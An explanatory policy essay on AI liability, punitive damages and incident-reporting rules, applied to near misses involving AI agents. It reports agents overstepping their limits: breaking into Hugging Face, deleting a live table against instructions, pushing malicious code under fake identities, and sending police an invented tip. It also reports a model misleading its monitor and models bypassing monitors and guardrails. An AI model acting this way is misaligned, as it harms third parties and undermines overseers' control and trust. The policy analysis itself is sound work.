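A developer using a capability threshold doesn't have to wait for misconduct. It decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards, and tests for them before release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this with a *risk threshold*, which directly limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

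Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base many decisions on alone. They warn that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would raise the risk above it, and base most decisions on those capabilities.

The second of these steps requires an assumption about how often the capability would be used. A capability-based standard works well when the danger is that a person will misuse the model, as with instructions for making a virus, because the person supplies the intention and the model only has to comply. But when an agent may cause harm on its own initiative, its capability doesn't show how often it would do so.

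A developer can use both standards, relying on capability to decide which safeguards a model needs before release and on conduct to decide whether to tighten them afterwards. Conduct can also correct the results of capability tests. An agent that breaks into a real company has shown that it is able to, whatever it scored before release, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that an agent lacks the ability.

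### Charging developers for disasters that didn't happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes using lawsuits over smaller harms to make developers pay for the risk of much larger ones. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which nobody could collect compensation, because the developer would be bankrupt or there might be no court left to sue in. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says that, as he understands it, liability insurance currently tops out at around $10 billion. A developer that expects to pay only for smaller harms has too little reason to prevent larger ones.

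Weil's remedy is *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. The developer could not have been sure beforehand that the system would misbehave in such a limited way. Weil would therefore have the court add a share of the catastrophic harm that the developer risked. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, calculates a plaintiff's share as

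S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

Here *N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to collect damages for. *C_P* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm that the developer's actions should be expected to cause. *E_P* measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E_A* is the average of that measure over all compensable injuries.

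Suppose a system had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, *N* is $1 billion. If the total compensable harm is $50 million, each dollar of compensation adds $20 in punitive damages, so a patient who lost $2 million would receive $40 million in punitive damages. If precautions against her kind of injury did only half as much as average to reduce the catastrophic risk, her punitive damages would be $20 million.

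The last ratio is meant to stop companies from preventing only the small harms that lead to lawsuits. If a developer filters out rude replies, fewer customers may sue, but the risk of catastrophe hardly changes. Rude replies should therefore lead to almost no punitive damages.

Weil would have experts estimate *N* as it should have looked when the developer trained or released the system, without raising it because of the incident. This guards against outcome bias and suits a court deciding what the developer should have known. But a developer deciding what permissions to give the system in future should use everything the incident revealed.

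Weil's shortcut for estimating *C_T* can make developers pay too little. He suggests that the estimate should be fairly easy because the owner will withdraw a system once it misbehaves, so the court need only add up the compensable harm it actually did. If the patient with the $2 million loss were the only victim, she would then receive the full $1 billion. But if only one such system in four injured anybody before its withdrawal, developers would pay an average of $250 million for a $1 billion risk. They would pay the right amount on average only if *C_T* were the harm that someone could have expected beforehand, which is much harder to estimate.

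The legal obstacles are also considerable. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and Weil acknowledges in his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that his proposal may violate the constitutional right to due process, that compensable harms correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find, and that damages would give developers only a noisy signal about what to fix.

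Plaintiffs would often have to prove negligence as well. Weil wants courts to apply *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, as companies that blast with dynamite already do. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, supports this but notes that courts have traditionally reserved the rule for activities that risk physical harm. Under strict liability, courts judge the activity by its danger, but the plaintiff must still have suffered a loss.

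The break-in at Hugging Face is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind, because it caused limited losses but could have gone much further. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil concedes that the catastrophic risk may have been small, since the evidence suggests that the models were only trying to get the answers to their test. He adds that this narrow goal was the only barrier left once they had escaped. Such a goal isn't a safeguard, because it is a property of the model, and the next model may have a different one.

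### When nobody has been injured

Weil calls such cases near misses, but somebody has suffered a loss in all of them. The shop's deletion would not qualify because nobody lost anything, so *C_P* and the punitive damages are both zero, however large the risk was. A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Foom Liability*, an earlier proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, objected more generally that liability is for harms, not risks. Hanson wants liability to be higher the closer an event comes to disaster, but he too has in mind events in which an AI system hurts someone.

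Weil replies that the threat of damages could be enough. If developers expect that a dangerous system will probably injure a few people before it can cause a catastrophe, they have a reason to be careful from the start, even if no case reaches court. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his approach would fail for catastrophic risks that are unlikely to give warning through smaller injuries. An agent that causes no trouble for a year and then deletes a company's data and backups together would be a small-scale example.

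Courts can also order a company to change what it does. In September 2026, a non-profit law group sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants the court to prevent further attacks and that OpenAI calls the case without merit. Such an order suits a dangerous propensity better than damages do, because it is meant to prevent the next act. But a plaintiff generally must show a legal right to sue, which would be difficult for a stranger who had only read about the shop's deletion.

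Insurers don't need an injured plaintiff to raise a premium. They can do so after a harmless incident, just as a car insurer can after a speeding ticket. Weil would require developers of advanced systems to carry liability insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure the risks that private companies can't, also at prices that reflect the risk. Either kind of insurer would have to estimate how often the conduct will recur and how much damage it could do, and the developer holds most of the logs needed for those estimates.

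## What AI incident rules count when no one is harmed

Insurers and regulators can respond to a harmless incident only if they hear about it, which usually depends on which incidents the reporting rules cover. Federal guidance in the United States now defines an incident by what the AI agent did, but it is voluntary. The reporting laws of California, New York and the European Union mostly apply only after someone has been harmed.

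### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST (the US national standards institute), the NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while organisations train and test AI agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" because of a recent executive order on official terminology, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes.

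Under the guidance, a *control incident* occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits count only if the operator set them to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight, but they may be implicit. An action can qualify without harming anyone. National Law Review reports that the agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions.

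A *control near miss* is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. It differs from the near misses discussed so far, which came close to causing harm. If an agent escapes from its sandbox and then does nothing, that is a control incident even if nobody was close to being hurt. If the agent finds a way out but a monitor shuts it down before it escapes, that is probably a control near miss.

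NIST's earlier workshop slides from May, *AI Incident Response*, proposed defining "AI-induced incidents" as harm resulting from the use or failure of AI. The October definition is mainly for training and testing, and NIST hasn't settled its approach to other settings. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add to its general incident guidance a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

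### What California, New York and the EU require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
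2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

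Only SB 53's deception clause can apply when no one is harmed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, although they quote the law's whistleblower definition, which also counts property damage after a theft of weights. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, legislators added the requirement of death or bodily injury in late amendments.

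The clause on catastrophic risk is ambiguous even when harm occurs. Suppose an agent's cyberattack could foreseeably have cost $2 billion but actually cost $1 million. The clause requires only "harm", so it might cover this attack, but it is odd to say that the risk of a billion-dollar loss materialised when the loss was a thousandth of that. If the clause doesn't cover the attack, a developer wouldn't have to report a serious break-in unless the damage was enormous or someone was injured.

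New York also moved towards requiring harm. The governor signed its RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the original bill, published by the New York State Senate, a safety incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested could qualify. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced this definition with California's four kinds of incident.

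The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems report these incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report them to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident.

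As Gomez and colleagues observe, all four results involve harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. A system can infringe someone's rights without injuring anyone. But the exception is hard to use because a developer must first list the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its data.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions that governments can adopt. Under these definitions, an AI *incident* requires actual harm, while an AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Safety engineers would use "hazard" for the agent's permission to delete, whereas the OECD's term also covers the deletion itself.

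### The same three events under each definition

The shop's agent deleted a live table that happened to be unused. In the UK test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented murder tip to the Philadelphia police, but it ended up in spam.

| Rule | Deleted table | Refused malicious code | False police tip | Report to whom, and how fast |
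|---|---|---|---|---|
| American guidance (voluntary) | Incident or near miss, depending on "significant"; unclear whether it applies to the shop | Incident | Probably an incident; "significant" is unclear | NIST and the NSA, after any report the law requires |
| California's SB 53 | No; the shop is not a developer | Probably not; the model deceived an outsider | No | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
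| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No; the shop is not a developer | Probably not, for the same reason | No | New York's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | No | No | National authorities or the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days |
| OECD definitions | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard | Nobody; the definitions create no duty |

In both American states, a developer has only 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This shorter deadline doesn't make any more harmless events reportable, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

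The shop's deletion broke an explicit instruction, so the guidance would cover it if the guidance applied to the shop. But the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, and say only that the practices may apply to businesses that use such agents. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA's description of the intended audience, which emphasises unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

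The attack on the software project fits the guidance best, because nobody had told the agent to attack a real project. SB 53's deception clause doesn't cover the fake identities, because it applies only to deception of the developer, and Mythos 5 used them to deceive the maintainer. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't have applied, because AISI designed the test to measure hacking skill rather than to elicit deception of Anthropic.

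Anthropic had not forbidden Haiku 4.5 to submit forms, so the tip was a control incident only if it broke an implicit limit. It probably did, since no company wants its model to send the police invented evidence. California's law would not apply if Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with less computing power than the law's threshold. Even if the law did apply, it would not cover the tip, which injured nobody and wasn't an attempt to subvert Anthropic's controls.

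So none of these laws clearly required anyone to report any of the three events. The public knows about the attack and the tip largely because AISI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. TechRadar's article counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, but estimates the true number at over 80. The higher figure is hard to check because the article doesn't list the cases, and its author's company sells security services. By the article's count, about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Disclosure could also be slow. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal 84 days after its agent got in.

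California's regulator can still learn of a harmless event indirectly. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to report near misses, the state could enforce that promise even though the law doesn't require such reports.

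### Words that decide what counts

An action is *uninstructed* if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Suppose the agent deletes `orders_old_2` because its description contains the words "test data, delete when tidying". Although the agent does the same thing for the same reason whoever wrote those words, the deletion is not a control incident if an attacker wrote them. It might be one if a developer wrote them years ago, because a stale comment is hardly an instruction from the operator.

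The agencies make this distinction because the AI system is the target of an attack in an ordinary cybersecurity incident but the source of the problem in a control incident. The shop would respond to an attacker by finding out how he got in, and it might have to report the attack under other rules. But TechRadar's author objects that the exclusion overlooks the victims, whose data is gone either way. The exclusion also matters to anyone estimating the agent's propensity, because an agent that obeys planted text in one database will probably obey it in another. The shop should therefore log such deletions with the others and record the cause separately.

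The exclusion is harder to apply when one agent misleads another. In the most extreme case, eight of the nine bad runs by Mythos 5 in the UK test went wrong only because of accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. If that agent counts as an adversarial source, the later agents' actions were instructed, and only one run contains a control incident. But agents misleading one another seems exactly the kind of problem the guidance is for. The agencies could avoid excluding the other eight runs by counting only people, or agents working for them, as adversarial sources.

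*Significant* could describe the action or its effects. Deleting a live table without checking is a significant action, even if nobody uses the table and the deletion has no significant effect. If operators judge significance by effects, they will bring back the outcome-based standard, and agencies will hear little about near misses. Operators could avoid this by asking how bad the most credible accident would have been, as airlines do in Event Risk Classification. The deletion is significant by that measure because the shop could have lost every open order.

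People tend to overestimate how *reasonably foreseeable* an event was once they know it happened. The risk that an agent will confuse two tables seems obvious after it has done so. Operators could reduce this bias by listing in advance the failures they expect. The guidance already calls for a structured risk assessment before a training run or test. An event on the list was foreseeable. For any other event, the operator should ask whether a competent assessor would have listed it.

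SB 53's deception clause requires a *materially increased* risk but doesn't define how large the increase must be or what to compare it with. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is prone to deceive its monitors. It estimates the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 if the model is prone to this and one in a million if it isn't. The developer then catches the model in a deception that is 100 times as likely from a model prone to deceive its monitors as from one that isn't. The chance that the model is prone to this rises to about 50%, and the estimated yearly risk of catastrophe rises from about two in a million to about 51 in a million. The new estimate is about 25 times the earlier one but still only about one in 20,000. A regulator would probably call this increase material, but a developer looking only at the final figure might not.

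It is also unclear what counts as deception. Mythos 5 misled one of Anthropic's monitors during the PyPI upload by writing that everything was simulated. This was a deceptive technique if the model wrote it to fool the monitor, but probably not if the model was only rationalising what it was already inclined to do, even though the monitor would have failed in the same way. Anthropic's researchers couldn't establish with confidence what the model believed, so a state official reading a short incident report has little chance of doing so.

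When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts its 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder to delay a report by putting off a decision. In both states, however, the deadline may never start if the developer never reads its logs.

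### What other industries have learned about near-miss reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, collect incident reports. Wei and Heim found that few systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold someone accountable, because these aims call for different designs. People are less likely to report voluntarily to an agency that may fine them for what they disclose. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI may need several systems, each with a single aim.

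American aviation separates the two aims. Pilots and other staff report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalise pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Reporting does not protect a pilot from responsibility for an accident or a crime. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, such as air traffic controllers, flight attendants and technicians.

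One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that people reported 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife to the FAA. Most of these collisions do no damage, so people will evidently report harmless events if reporting is easy. But a crew usually knows when it has hit a bird, and is unlikely to be blamed for it. An AI company may have to search millions of transcripts to find an incident, and the incident may be its own fault, so we shouldn't expect it to report as large a share.

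In the same study, air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had come from other sources. A study of one emergency department found that patients, their families and risk managers helped to identify incidents that medical staff had not reported. The people an AI agent affects may likewise know things that its developer doesn't. The maintainer of the software project knew how close he had come to approving the code, and the Philadelphia police could check what their filter did with other tips. California and New York will accept reports from the public, but only of critical safety incidents, so neither the maintainer nor the police would have had a qualifying incident to report.

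These studies measure how many events people report, not how many accidents the reports prevented. Prevented accidents are much harder to measure because industries such as aviation were also improving their equipment and training while they collected reports.

Public health officials don't always wait for harm to spread. Gomez and colleagues note that under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report a single case of smallpox. They would use a similar short list for AI, including the theft of a model's weights and loss of the developer's control. They think a report before any confirmed harm is justified when three conditions hold together:

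- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

The deleted table meets at most the first condition, since the shop could restore a backup and can see everything that happened. The malicious code comes closer to meeting the conditions, because if the maintainer had accepted it, other people might have installed it within hours, and neither AISI nor Anthropic could have seen what it did on their machines. Whether severe harm was likely depends on what the code would have done.

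Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents and variations of them. One was a security hole in a platform for AI agents, which had done limited harm but could have done severe harm if attackers had exploited it. Under their near-miss criterion, it warranted an international alert but not a full emergency response. The criteria excluded an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, although the researchers describe it as a near miss. The researchers chose the cases and applied the criteria themselves, so the exercise shows where such rules can fail but not how well officials would apply them.

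### Would near-miss reports swamp regulators?

OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails. If each case became a separate report, an office with a few staff could miss the important ones. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed justified warnings, and a regulator with a backlog of reports could easily do the same.

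Sorting reports takes much less time than investigating them. Suppose a regulator receives 20,000 reports a year, spends 15 minutes sorting each and investigates the most serious 1% for 40 hours each. That comes to 13,000 hours, or about eight full-time staff. Those staff would need technical skills that governments find hard to hire, and the regulator would still have to correctly identify the most serious reports. Some companies might also report every trivial event to protect themselves.

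Grouping reports with the same cause would reduce the number further. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require banks to combine related incidents that share a root cause. Under a similar rule, the UK test would produce one report covering 19 actions rather than 19 reports, and the regulator could more easily see that most of the actions came from one long effort by one agent. Gomez and colleagues criticise both SB 53 and the EU AI Act for lacking such a rule, because many small events can add up to a serious problem that is not visible in any single report.

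A developer could report the rate of conduct that happens every day instead of reporting each event. Gomez and colleagues suggest this for harms that never stop completely, such as psychological harm from chatbots. They borrow the idea from banks, which track losses from fraud and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance.

The same method would work for harmless misconduct. If a service normally sees 1,000 unchecked deletions a day and they occur independently, chance alone would move the daily count by about 32 in either direction, so a day with 1,100 would be a clear sign that something had changed. In practice, deletions will cluster around particular customers and updates, so the developer would need to set its tolerance from past data. A steady rate can still be unacceptable, and rare conduct such as an attack on a real company still needs its own report.

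### Would they punish candour?

Companies worry that a report will become evidence against them. SB 53 penalizes companies for failing to report an incident rather than for having one, but a report could reveal that a company had broken its own safety framework, which can also lead to a penalty. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the federal definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and court-ordered document disclosure. They also expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. A company that voluntarily reports a near miss may therefore help a future plaintiff show that it knew about the danger.

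California and New York partly address this by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. Officials can still share reports with other parts of government, and both states will publish anonymised summaries every year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Removing names may not hide which company a report is about, since only a handful of companies train models this large. A summary that mentioned an agent with fake identities and a refused software change would identify Mythos 5 to anyone who followed the news.

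The federal guidance directs voluntary reports to NIST, which doesn't fine companies and could collect near-miss reports as NASA does in aviation. But NASA's programme works largely because the FAA promised to waive penalties for pilots who report, and the guidance can't bind a court or a state attorney general. Legislators could give near-miss reports similar protection, at least against fines, while still allowing regulators to restrict the AI system and victims to sue.

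Publishing the numbers can also penalise the company that searches most carefully. Suppose two developers each have agents that delete 1,000 live tables without checking. If one developer finds 900 of the deletions and the other finds 100, the first will report nine times as many, and a customer comparing the totals will probably choose the second. A regulator could correct for this by requiring each company to report how many runs it searched and how many planted incidents its search found.

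Companies currently risk little by concealing incidents. If a large developer has a one in ten chance of being caught concealing a critical safety incident, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation makes the expected cost $100,000. That is at most 0.02% of the developer's annual revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of models above the computing threshold must also report, but SB 53's penalties for failing to report don't apply to them. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law appears to require reporting the shop's deletion, the refused code or the false tip, so concealing them would probably have brought no penalty.
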